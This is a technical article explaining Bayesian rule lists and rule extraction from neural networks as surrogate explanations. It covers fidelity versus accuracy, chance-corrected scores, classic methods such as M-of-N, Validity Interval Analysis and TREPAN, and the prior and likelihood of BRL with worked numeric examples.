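# Bayesian Rule Lists and Rule Extraction as Explanations of Deep Neural Networks

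## Rules, surrogate models and fidelity

A Bayesian rule list is a short series of if-then statements, read from the top, that gives a probability for each possible outcome of a case. An algorithm learns the list from data, balancing how well the list predicts against a prior preference for few, short rules. Rule extraction is the older practice of looking for readable rules that reproduce a trained neural network's answers. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces it to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant published a routine for extracting logical rules from a simple network. Researchers can combine the two by fitting a rule list to a network's answers and offering the list as an explanation of the network. How much to trust that explanation depends on how well the list matches the network, and the obvious way of measuring the match can mislead badly.

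### Lists, sets and trees

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, learned the following list from the passenger records of the Titanic.

| | Antecedent | Probability of survival | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| if | male and adult | 21% | 19–23% |
| else if | 3rd class | 44% | 38–51% |
| else if | 1st class | 96% | 92–99% |
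| else | (none: default rule) | 88% | 82–94% |

The "if" part of a rule is its antecedent, which consists of one or more conditions joined by "and". The "then" part is the consequent. Here it is a probability of survival with an interval that expresses the model's uncertainty; in other lists it is a class, such as "survived". The last line is the default rule, which has no antecedent and applies to everyone who matches none of the lines above (on the Titanic, women and children in second class and women in the crew).

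The order of the rules matters because the first line whose antecedent holds determines the prediction. A man travelling first class therefore gets 21%, although the third line would give him 96%. Similarly, the 44% figure applies only to third-class women and children, since the first line has already taken out the men. Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, illustrate the problem with a toy list for animals: if it has feathers, bird; else if it has two legs, chimpanzee. The second rule is tolerable only because the first has already removed the birds; on its own, it would classify them as chimpanzees. The paper concludes that long lists are hard to read, because each rule applies only when none of the rules above it does. That seems right, and it is one reason to prefer lists of four lines to lists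 of forty.

A rule set has no order. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) defines it in its simplest form, in which a case is positive if it satisfies at least one rule and negative otherwise. When a set has rules for different classes, they can overlap and conflict. Yang and colleagues imagine one rule that predicts a delay for flights in a storm and another that predicts punctuality for flights over ten hours; a long flight in a storm satisfies both. *No silver bullet*, a paper on the limits of readable models, points out that such a set does not define a classifier. It needs an added method for resolving conflicts, and a common one is a vote. In *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski, 2024), every rule that covers the case votes with a weight equal to its measured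 quality.

A decision tree tests a condition at its root and at each branch, and each leaf holds a prediction. A rule list is a tree in which a true condition leads straight to a prediction and a false one leads to the next condition. One can also rewrite any tree as a list by joining the conditions along each path into a single antecedent. The list may be much longer than the tree, but much of what researchers have learned about extracting trees from networks also applies to lists.

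### What a neural network computes

A neural network takes in a row of numbers and passes it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its own weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

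$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b).$$

The number $h$ for a unit between the input and the output is its hidden activation. The final layer produces one number per class, and the class with the largest number is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the answers fit the labels in the training data.

A single unit can still be described by readable rules. In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997), Craven and Shavlik give an example with five yes-or-no inputs, weighted 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, that outputs 1 when the weighted sum exceeds 9. If the first two inputs are true and the fifth is false, the sum is at least 10 whatever the other two inputs are, so "inputs 1 and 2 and not 5" is a valid rule for the unit. Without "not 5", the sum can fall to 6 and the rule fails. Three rules of this kind describe the unit completely.

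The method can't be extended to a whole network simply by repeating it. One obstacle is size. Craven and Shavlik wrote of hundreds or thousands of parameters, and VGG-19, a standard image classifier in the 2010s, has about 144 million. A worse obstacle is that the effect of any input depends on the values of the others, so no weight has a fixed effect on the outcome. Hidden units also rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A meaningful feature tends to appear as a pattern of activation across many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns, so a weight of 4 leading into one of these units can't be read as a reason for the output.

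### Surrogates, and where the labels come from

Since nobody can read the weights, the usual recourse is a surrogate: a simple model that imitates the complex one and serves as an explanation of it. Vidal and Ferry state the task as an optimisation. Given a network $f$, choose from some readable family $\mathcal{G}$ (trees, say, or rule lists) the model $g$ that minimises

$$L(g,f) + \lambda R(g),$$

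where $L$ measures disagreement with the network, $R$ measures complexity, and $\lambda$ sets the price of complexity. In a Bayesian rule list the prior does the work of $R$.

A global surrogate covers all the inputs of interest. A local one covers a single case and its surroundings. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, builds the local kind by generating random neighbours of the case, collecting the network's answer for each, and fitting a small tree to those answers. (Craven and Shavlik used the same two words differently: their "global" rules describe a whole network and their "local" rules describe individual units.)

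Methods also differ in how much of the network they use. The field still follows the taxonomy in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Pedagogical extraction runs cases through the network and fits rules to the inputs and outputs alone. Decompositional extraction also uses the network's weights or hidden activations. In its classic form, it finds rules for each unit, as in the five-input example, and then chains them from input to output. Eclectic extraction combines the two approaches.

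A rule list fitted to a network's predictions is a pedagogical surrogate. The same procedure would work unchanged on a random forest or any other classifier that can be queried. This is convenient, but it also means the procedure uses no information about how the network computes its predictions.

Extracting rules from a model differs from ordinary rule learning mainly in the labels the rule learner receives. Kozielski and colleagues write $R$ for rules learned from the data with the true labels, and $RM$ for rules learned from the same data with the predictions of a model $M$ as labels. The change in code is small. The *ReasonX* code for a global surrogate trains a network, stores its predictions, and passes them to an ordinary tree learner in place of the true labels.

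The Bayesian rule list that Letham and colleagues published is an $R$. They learned their main example from the records of 12,586 patients and from whether each patient later had a stroke, and none of the methods they compared it with was a neural network. The list is a readable classifier, but it does not explain a network because no network was involved. The literature does not always make this distinction. *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (Buhrmester, Münch and Arens, 2019) includes the Bayesian rule list in a table of explainers for deep networks, next to methods that do analyze a network. A Bayesian rule list belongs in such a table only when it is learned from labels that the network supplies.

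### Fidelity and accuracy

The standard score for a surrogate is fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. Accuracy has the same formula with the true label $y_i$ in place of $f(x_i)$. It is easy to take one for the other, and an invented example shows how far apart they can lie. A network sorts ten emails into spam and not spam. List A reads "if the email asks for money then spam, else not spam". List B reads "if the sender is unknown then spam, else not spam".

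| Email | Asks for money | Unknown sender | Truth | Network | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | spam | spam | spam | spam |
| 2 | yes | yes | spam | spam | spam | spam |
| 3 | yes | yes | spam | spam | spam | spam |
| 4 | yes | no | spam | not | spam | not |
| 5 | yes | no | spam | not | spam | not |
| 6 | no | yes | not | spam | not | spam |
| 7 | no | yes | not | spam | not | spam |
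| 8 | no | no | not | not | not | not |
| 9 | no | no | not | not | not | not |
| 10 | no | no | spam | spam | not | not |

List A is right about nine out of ten emails but matches the network on only five, so it has 90% accuracy and 50% fidelity. List B has 50% accuracy and 90% fidelity. List A is better for filtering mail, but list B better explains what the network does, because it shows that the network relies mostly on the sender and therefore misclassifies emails 4 to 7.

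The two scores do constrain each other. Say the list is right in a share $a$ of cases and the network in a share $b$. Whenever both are right they agree, and whenever exactly one is right they disagree, from which it follows that

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |a-b|.$$

The network in the table is right six times out of ten, so list A's fidelity had to be between 50% and 70%, and list B's between 10% and 90%. If a list and a network are each 95% accurate, the lower bound is 90%, even if whoever built the list never ran the network. A high fidelity score on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a list has captured anything particular to the network. Most of the evidence comes from the cases that the network gets wrong.

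Zhou argued that rule extraction can serve two different aims, which conflict when the network makes a mistake. Rules that copy the mistake lose accuracy, while rules that correct it lose fidelity, so rules with 100% fidelity can be no more accurate than the network. Andrews and colleagues had proposed judging extracted rules on both accuracy and fidelity, along with consistency across training runs and comprehensibility. Zhou replied that this mixes up the two aims. If the aim is a good readable classifier and the network is only a means of getting one, fidelity is irrelevant. If the aim is to understand or explain the network, accuracy is irrelevant, and rules that are more accurate than the network are a bad sign.

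Accuracy and fidelity also differ in published results. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), reported both for trees that their program TREPAN extracted from networks. On heart-disease data, the tree had 81.8% accuracy and 94.1% fidelity. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the tree had 87.6% accuracy and 85.7% fidelity, so the more accurate tree matched its network less closely. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict quantities instead of classes and found several high-fidelity surrogates that predicted worse than plain linear models fitted directly to the data. Those surrogates reproduced most of the network's behaviour but missed the part that gave it its predictive advantage.

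### The constant answer as a baseline

Fidelity can also be misleadingly high when a network gives the same answer in most cases. Suppose a network answers "no" in 90 cases out of 100. An empty list, which has no rules except the default "no", matches it in those 90 cases, so it has 90% fidelity without explaining anything. Adding one rule that picks out two of the ten "yes" cases and nothing else raises fidelity to 92%, but the list still misses eight of the ten answers that people would want explained.

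The remedy is to report how much of the gap above the constant answer the surrogate closes. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines such a score as

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{disagreement of the surrogate with the network}}{\text{disagreement of a reference predictor with the network}}.$$

Burger measures disagreement by squared differences between probabilities. For yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, this is the share of mismatches. With the constant "no" as the reference, the score in the example is $1 - \frac{8/100}{10/100} = 0.2$. The empty list scores 0, a perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate worse than the constant scores below 0.

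Cohen's kappa is an older correction with a similar purpose. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance if the two sets of answers kept their frequencies but had nothing to do with each other:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

In the example, $p_e = 0.90 \times 0.98 + 0.10 \times 0.02 = 0.884$, and $\kappa$ is about 0.31. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) counts a rule as a faithful surrogate only if kappa is at least 0.8 and the rule passes other tests. A third option, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes in its review of explanation metrics, is to compute fidelity separately for each class. Here fidelity is 100% for "no" and 20% for "yes". These per-class figures are perhaps harder to misread than the others.

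Imbalanced data are common in the fields where people most want readable rules. In the data used by Letham and colleagues, 14% of patients had a stroke within the year. In the hospital data used by Yang and colleagues, 6.71% of intensive-care patients returned to the unit within a week of discharge, so always predicting "no" would be correct for about 93% of patients. A network trained on such data will often predict "no" for nearly as large a share of patients, so rules with 93% fidelity to that network may match it no better than a constant "no" would.

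All these scores also depend on the query distribution, which is the distribution of inputs used to compare the surrogate with the network (or, when fitting, of the inputs that the network labels). Burger trained a small network on artificial two-dimensional data, chose 50 points where it was almost undecided between two classes, and fitted a simple surrogate around each. Skill was 0.742 when averaged over the whole neighbourhood of each point, but 0.258 within a short distance of the point being explained. The surrogates and the network were the same in both measurements, but the distant inputs were easier to match and far more numerous.

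The choice of inputs matters because a network returns an output for any row of numbers, including rows that could not occur in real data. When Burger generated new inputs by adding random noise to census records, about 73% of them broke physical constraints, such as age and capital gains not being negative. Using noise that preserved the correlations between features did not lower this share. A surrogate fitted to such inputs largely describes the network's outputs for impossible records.

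## Early rule extraction from small networks, 1988–2001

### Expert systems and the cost of rules

In the 1980s, programs for medical diagnosis or fault-finding were usually expert systems, which chain together if-then rules that programmers have collected from a human expert. Collecting and debugging those rules was the slowest and most expensive part of the work. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, describes how to avoid it by training a network on past cases and using the network in place of the rules. His system, MACIE, still justified each conclusion with an if-then rule, although it stored only a table of integer weights.

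Gallant gives a small example of how to extract a rule from such a table. A true input counts as +1, a false one as −1 and an unknown one as 0, and the network outputs the conclusion with the largest weighted sum. So far the user has entered only that V2 is true.

| Conclusion | Constant | Weight of V1 | Weight of V2 | Weight of V3 | Current sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
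| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 leads G2 by 7. The two unknown inputs can change that gap by at most |2 − 3| + |−5 + 4| = 2, so the program can rule out G2 immediately. G3 leads G1 by only 3, and V3 alone could change that gap by 9, so the program requests the value of V3. If V3 is true, G1 wins whatever V1 is, so "if V2 and V3 then G1" is a valid rule.

MACIE worked out its rules one case at a time, but other researchers wanted rules for a whole network, often to check or correct existing beliefs about a subject. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, started from rules that biologists had published for recognising promoters in DNA. Applied strictly, those rules recognised none of 53 known promoters. They wanted to use a network to repair the rules and then extract the repaired rules in readable form.

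### Reading rules from weights

Craven (1996) points out in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that each of $n$ yes-or-no inputs can appear in an antecedent as true, as false or not at all, so finding all the valid rules of a network means searching $3^n$ possible antecedents. For a single unit, the sign of each weight determines whether its input could help as true or as false, which reduces the number to $2^n$. With 20 inputs, that is about 3.5 billion antecedents for the network and about a million for the unit. Sethi and Yoo showed in 1994 that trying the heaviest weights first reduces the search further, to the order of $2^n\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, but this is still exponential.

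Saito and Nakano published one of the first extraction methods in 1988. They capped the number of conditions in a rule, but even with a cap of four, they obtained more than 400 rules for just one of their network's 23 outputs. They also tested each rule with the inputs it did not mention switched off, so they could accept a rule that fails when one of those inputs is on.

Many of the rules in such a collection repeat each other. For example, a unit with four inputs of weight 2 and a threshold of 5 fires when any three inputs are active, because three add up to 6 and two add up to only 4. Describing this with "and" takes four rules, one for each choice of three inputs, but they are equivalent to one rule, "if at least 3 of these 4 are on". For a unit with ten inputs of weight 2 and a threshold of 9, the single rule "if at least 5 of these 10 are on" replaces 252 "and" rules.

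Towell and Shavlik designed their method, M-of-N, to find rules of this form. It relies on an earlier program of theirs, KBANN, which turns hand-written rules into a network. Each rule becomes a unit, with heavy weights on the conditions in the rule and light weights on everything else, and ordinary training then adjusts the weights. Afterwards M-of-N does the following:

1. Group the links into each unit by similar weight.
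2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Delete groups that cannot change whether the unit fires, or that never mattered for a training example.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds, since the earlier steps may have shifted when units fire.
5. Write each unit as a rule with a threshold and a few weights.
6. Where possible, rewrite that rule without weights, as "at least M of these N".

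In their example, a unit has three links whose weights average 6.1 and four whose weights average 1.1. One heavy link plus all four light ones gives 10.5, and two heavy links alone give 12.2. If the threshold lies between these totals, the light links make no difference, and the unit reduces to the rule "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

For promoters, the method reduced a network of about 3,000 links to nine rules. For comparison, Towell and Shavlik also searched for ordinary rules in the same domain and found 322. Several of the nine rules still carried weights, and Towell and Shavlik admitted that they were "somewhat murky". But the extracted rules were still informative. They dropped the biologists' requirement for a particular twist in the DNA.

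On the training examples, the rules matched the network's answer 99% of the time for promoters and 93% of the time for splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of a gene's message. When the network was wrong, however, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. These two percentages are rough because the network made few mistakes on examples it had trained on. The promoter task has only two possible answers, so the rules corrected about 90% of the network's mistakes on it. Towell and Shavlik thought that deleting the light links had removed some overfitting, meaning quirks of the training data that the network had absorbed. But the rules explain the network incompletely, because they leave out the light links that probably caused its errors.

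The method also requires every unit to be almost fully on or off, and the hidden units to keep the meanings they had in the original hand-written rules. A network that starts from random weights can't meet the second condition, because its hidden units have no initial meanings.

### Proving rules with intervals

Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, tested rules against the whole network, so the hidden units did not have to be meaningful. The method, Validity Interval Analysis, assigns each unit an interval that must contain its activation, then narrows the intervals until they stop shrinking or contradict each other.

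To prove a rule of the form "if the inputs lie within these ranges, then class C", one assumes that some input within the ranges produces "not C". A forward pass finds the lowest and highest sum that each unit can receive, given the intervals in the layer below. A backward pass finds the lowest and highest activation that each unit in the lower layer can have, given the intervals above it. Both passes use linear programming, a technique for maximising or minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. This works even though the function inside each unit is curved, because the function always rises and an interval of activations therefore corresponds to an interval of sums. If the intervals end in a contradiction, no input within the ranges can produce "not C", so the rule holds. One can refute a rule in the same way, by assuming C and reaching a contradiction.

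The backward pass lets Validity Interval Analysis prove rules that a forward pass alone can't. For example, a network might have an input $x$ between 0 and 1, two hidden units that each pass on $x$ unchanged, and an output equal to the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0, so the rule "the output is below 0.5" is true. A forward pass alone can't establish this, because it only limits each hidden unit to between 0 and 1, which allows any output from −1 to 1. Craven notes that a test Gallant published in 1993 had this weakness. Validity Interval Analysis starts by assuming that the output is at least 0.5. The backward pass shows that the first hidden unit must then be at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.5, so $x$ must be exactly 0.5. Another forward pass gives an output of 0, which contradicts the assumption and proves the rule.

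The method never accepts a false rule, but it can fail to prove a true one because it treats each layer of weights separately, which may leave the intervals wider than the range of values the network can produce. Checking rules against networks is still a research topic, as in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025). For some networks, later methods can determine exactly whether a rule holds.

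Thrun tried the method on a network that had learned to compute the position of a robot arm's tip from its five joint angles. The rules were to separate safe joint settings from those in which the arm would hit the table. Each rule started as a single setting, and the program widened its ranges as long as it could still prove the rule. Some of the rules were very general. One guaranteed safety with only upper limits on two joint angles (90.5° and 27.3°) and covered 17.1% of all joint settings.

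Covering the rest was much harder. The first ten rules covered 30.2% of the settings, the first thousand 61.6% and the first ten thousand 84.4%. The boundary between safe and unsafe is curved, so rules made of ranges can only fill the space beside it with smaller and smaller boxes. Each rule has perfect fidelity wherever it applies, but ten thousand rules are too many for a person to read. Thrun remarked that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

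### Asking the network

Craven and Shavlik accepted approximate descriptions of a network in order to keep them short. Their program TREPAN treats extraction as an ordinary learning task, except that the learner can use the network as an oracle to label any input.

Each split in a decision tree divides the data, so the lower splits rest on very few examples. With 435 voting records, a node four splits down may have only about 25. TREPAN reduces this problem by using at least 1,000 cases to choose each split. When the training examples run short, it generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to the node being split and labels them with the network's outputs.

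The generated inputs are not entirely realistic because TREPAN draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, ignoring relationships between features. If the features were age and height, it would generate some toddlers who are six feet tall. Craven partly remedies this by re-estimating the distributions at each node from the training examples that reach it, and using the new estimates if they differ significantly from those at nodes higher up. If the tree split children from adults, heights on the children's branch would then be drawn only from children.

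TREPAN also grows its tree in an unusual order. It always expands the node where there is most fidelity to gain, measured by

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n)\times\bigl(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\bigr),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node $n$. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 95% fidelity, scores 0.02. A node that 10% reach, with 70% fidelity, scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first. A node becomes a leaf once the program is confident that at least 95% of the inputs there belong to one class. In the experiments, growth also stopped at 15 splits.

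TREPAN's splits can be "at least M of these N" tests. The same feature cannot appear in two such tests on one path, unless a test requires all its conditions to hold. Without this restriction, generating an input that passes every test could mean solving a satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves all such problems in polynomial time.

Craven and Shavlik tested the program on four two-class tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learned trees directly from the true labels. All percentages come from test examples. The last column is calculated from the others.

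| Task (examples) | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Splits, C4.5 | Splits, TREPAN | Network errors that TREPAN repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (303) | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 | 90% |
| Promoters (468) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA (20,000) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 | 58% |
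| Congressional votes (435) | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 | 83% |

For heart disease, the network is wrong in 15.5% of cases, the tree is wrong in 18.2%, and they disagree in 5.9%. With only two classes, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so both are wrong in (15.5 + 18.2 − 5.9)/2 = 13.9% of cases. The tree therefore repeats about 90% of the network's errors. For promoters, the tree repeats only 40% of the network's errors, even though its fidelity is 85.7%.

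These numbers suggest that the trees for heart disease and voting captured something particular to their networks, and that the promoter tree captured much less. But some cases are hard for any model, so even a C4.5 tree trained without the network would make some of the same errors. The 1996 paper doesn't report the C4.5 trees' fidelity, which makes it hard to tell how much the queries contributed.

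Counting splits also makes TREPAN's trees look a little simpler than they are, because one TREPAN split can contain several conditions. On the protein-coding problem, TREPAN's tree had 36 conditions and C4.5's had 155, but on the promoter problem TREPAN's had about 24 and C4.5's had 11.

### Why the methods did not carry over to deep networks

The networks in the TREPAN experiments had at most one hidden layer, with no more than 40 units. Lal and Mithal (2022) explain in *NN2Rules* that the older decompositional methods assumed a single hidden layer of units whose outputs stay close to 0 or 1. That assumption failed when researchers began switching to ReLU units in about 2011 because deeper networks trained better with them. The earlier example of a unit with four inputs of weight 2, now a ReLU with a bias of −5, outputs 0 with two inputs on, 1 with three, and 3 with four. "At least 3 of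 4" still correctly describes when the unit is active, but it doesn't capture that the next layer receives a signal three times as strong with four inputs on as with three.

Network size was a separate problem. Craven observed that a method that writes rules for every hidden unit produces more rules as the network grows, even if the larger network computes nothing more complicated. Small errors in one layer's rules also carry into the next layer's. Thrun hoped that Validity Interval Analysis would do better on deep networks, because proved rules cannot accumulate errors in this way. But each proof takes many runs of linear programming, and the slack from treating layers separately is likely to grow with every added layer.

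CRED, introduced in 2001, departed from earlier methods by fitting small decision trees to the network's units, which let it handle continuous inputs. Researchers later adapted it to networks with several hidden layers.

TREPAN works on deep networks too, because it uses only the network's outputs. But it needs input features that a reader can understand. A split on the brightness of one pixel among thousands explains very little, unlike a split on a patient's blood pressure.

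## The Bayesian rule list, 2013–2015

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, and doctors often estimate that risk with a score called CHADS2. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or a similar event. A doctor can calculate the score by hand, but it uses only five facts about the patient and is based on limited data. The study that introduced it followed 1,733 patients, of whom 94 had strokes. Only five patients had the maximum score of 6.

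In 2013, Letham, Rudin and colleagues proposed replacing such scores with rule lists learned from large medical databases, in *An Interpretable Stroke Prediction Model using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*. They called their method the Bayesian List Machine and published a revised version two years later as Bayesian Rule Lists, or BRL. They also meant the lists to replace opaque models such as random forests, which average the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. A doctor who reads a rule list is reading the model that makes the prediction, not a separate explanation that could misrepresent it. Other researchers later fit such lists to a neural network's predictions.

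Programs such as C4.5, its successor C5.0 and CART already produced readable classifiers, but they build trees greedily. They choose the best first split, then the best split within each branch, and never revisit earlier choices. A poor split at the top therefore harms everything below it. Searching all possible trees would avoid this, but there are far too many. Letham and colleagues narrowed the search by first collecting a few thousand promising antecedents, then looking for a good selection and order of them.

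### Mining candidate antecedents

The first step uses frequent itemset mining, which finds combinations of features that often occur together. The support of an antecedent is the share of cases that satisfy it. The user sets a minimum support and a maximum number of conditions, and the program returns every antecedent within those limits.

The program doesn't have to check every combination of conditions, because adding a condition to an antecedent can never increase its support. Suppose the minimum support is 10% and only 8% of patients have gout. "Gout" fails, so the program can skip "gout and diabetes" and every other combination that includes gout. Letham and colleagues used the FP-Growth algorithm. The textbook chapter *Decision Rules* points out that the choice of algorithm affects only the speed, since all the algorithms return the same antecedents.

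For the stroke data, the features were 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, plus age and sex. The drugs and medical conditions alone can form about 8.6 million pairs. Mining with a minimum support of 10% and at most two features per antecedent left between 2,162 and 2,240 candidates.

A minimum support can also remove useful antecedents when the outcome is rare. A condition that occurs in 30% of stroke patients and 2% of the others has an overall support of only about 6% if 14% of all patients have a stroke. In the 2013 version, Letham and colleagues dealt with this by mining each class separately, so an antecedent could qualify by being common among stroke patients alone.

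After mining, the method can build rules only from the itemsets it has found. These could contain "diabetes" but not "no diabetes", which requires a different mining technique. Numbers have to be cut into ranges beforehand, and the cut-offs for age were 50, 60, 70 and 80, so no list could show a jump in risk at 65. *Decision Rules* lists a related weakness, which is that rules describe a steady rise or fall badly because their predictions change in steps.

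Mining as many candidates as possible slows the search and doesn't reliably help. *Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data* (2025) compares BRL on exhaustively mined candidates with BRL on a much smaller pool selected with the help of a neural network. Even the exhaustive mining needed a 10% minimum support to keep the running time practical.

| Dataset | Candidates, exhaustive | Candidates, selected | Accuracy, exhaustive | Accuracy, selected | Seconds, exhaustive | Seconds, selected |
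|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 2,547 | 57 | 96.97% | 96.97% | 15 | 10 |
| Breast cancer | 2,047 | 290 | 71.13% | 71.46% | 17 | 15 |
| Mushroom | 5,093 | 493 | 99.87% | 99.82% | 244 | 167 |
| Chess | 19,312 | 1,518 | 96.21% | 95.93% | 321 | 119 |
| Spambase | 37,626 | 5,190 | 72.78% | 84.93% | 1,169 | 431 |

On four of the five datasets, pool size barely affected accuracy. On Spambase, a collection of emails, accuracy was 12 points lower with the larger pool, most likely because the search could not find the good lists among so many candidates.

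### The prior

The prior is a procedure for drawing a random list before seeing any outcomes. Call the set of candidates $\mathcal{A}$. One first draws the number of rules $m$, not counting the default. For each rule in turn, one then draws the number of conditions $c_j$ and picks an unused candidate $a_j$ with that many conditions, all of them being equally likely. The prior probability of a list $d = (a_1,\dots,a_m)$ is the product of the probabilities of these steps:

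$$p(d\mid\mathcal{A},\lambda,\eta) = p(m\mid\mathcal{A},\lambda)\prod_{j=1}^{m} p(c_j\mid c_{<j},\mathcal{A},\eta)\;p(a_j\mid a_{<j},c_j,\mathcal{A}),$$

where $<j$ marks the rules already drawn. The number of rules follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, truncated at the number of candidates:

$$p(m\mid\mathcal{A},\lambda) = \frac{\lambda^m/m!}{\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{A}|}\lambda^k/k!}.$$

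When there are many candidates, the expected number of rules is very close to $\lambda$, so the user can set $\lambda$ to a list length that seems reasonable. The number of conditions in each rule follows a Poisson distribution with parameter $\eta$, truncated to exclude zero, anything above the maximum, and any size whose candidates the list has already used up.

Suppose the pool contains 100 antecedents with one condition and 2,100 with two, and $\eta = 1$. The first rule then has one condition with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3. Each one-condition antecedent has a probability of 1/150, and each pair has a probability of 1/6,300. A pair therefore has to fit the outcomes considerably better than a single condition to be preferred.

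The same arithmetic shows that most of the preference for short lists comes from the number of possible lists at each length. The Poisson distribution alone penalizes length mildly: with $\lambda = 3$, a length of six is only about 4.4 times less likely than a length of three. But lists of the same length share that length's probability, and each additional one-condition rule divides it further among roughly 150 possibilities. A larger pool of candidate rules therefore increases the penalty on any particular rule, which is sensible because a larger pool is more likely to contain a rule that fits the data by luck.

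Letham and colleagues note that the last step can favor some candidates over others. For example, a hospital could give a higher prior probability to antecedents that are cheap to check. The prior of the 2013 version was harder to set. It was proportional to $1/(R + CA/M)^p$, where $R$ is the number of rules, $A$ their average number of conditions, $M$ the maximum number, and $C$ the relative importance of short rules. The strength $p$ has no natural unit, and Letham and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 5 on small benchmark datasets and 700 on the stroke data.

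### Scoring a list against the data

The likelihood measures how well a list accounts for the observed labels. Let $N_{j,l}$ be the number of cases with label $l$ that end up at rule $j$, with the default numbered 0. Rule $j$ gives each label an unknown probability, and $\theta_j$ is the vector of these probabilities.

One could estimate $\theta_j$ from the counts and ask how well the estimate fits, but a rule that applies to two cases would then often look perfect. BRL instead averages the probability of the labels over every value that $\theta_j$ could take. It weights those values by a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters $\alpha_l$ act like imaginary cases that the rule has seen in advance. With two classes and $\alpha_l = 1$, every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. The average has an exact formula:

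$$p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x},d,\alpha) = \prod_{j=0}^{m}\frac{\Gamma(\sum_l\alpha_l)}{\Gamma(\sum_l (N_{j,l}+\alpha_l))}\prod_l\frac{\Gamma(N_{j,l}+\alpha_l)}{\Gamma(\alpha_l)}.$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial, with $\Gamma(n+1) = n!$ for whole numbers. In the two-class case with $\alpha_l = 1$, a rule that catches $N_+$ positive and $N_-$ negative cases simply contributes

$$\frac{N_+!\;N_-!}{(N_++N_-+1)!}.$$

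If a data set has 20 cases, 11 positive and 9 negative, and a candidate rule's antecedent holds for 10 of the 20, should the list include the rule or only the default?

| List | Cases caught by | Positive | Negative | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the rule | the rule | 9 | 1 | 1/110 |
| With the rule | the default | 2 | 8 | 1/495 |
| Without the rule | the default | 11 | 9 | 1/3,527,160 |

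With the rule, the likelihood is 1/110 × 1/495 = 1/54,450, about 65 times the likelihood without it. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and there are ten candidate rules, each with one condition. The prior gives lengths zero and one equal probability, but ten different lists share the probability of length one, so the prior odds for this particular rule are 1/10. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of 65 gives posterior odds of about 6.5 in favour of including the rule. With 100 candidates, the posterior odds would be about 0.65, which would favour leaving it out.

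A useless rule lowers the likelihood even before the prior is applied. If the antecedent had split the cases into (6,4) and (5,5), the likelihood would have been 1/2,310 × 1/2,772, or 0.55 times the likelihood of the default alone, because the longer list requires estimating two probabilities instead of one, each from only half the data.

Once the list is fixed, the predicted probability of label $l$ at rule $j$ is

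$$\frac{N_{j,l}+\alpha_l}{\sum_k (N_{j,k}+\alpha_k)}.$$

In the example, the rule predicts "positive" with probability 10/12, or 83%, and the default predicts it with probability 3/12, or 25%. The 95% credible interval for the 83% is wide, from 59% to 98%, because it rests on ten cases. These intervals treat the list as fixed and measure only the uncertainty about the probability at that line, so a narrow interval does not mean that the rule itself was a clear choice.

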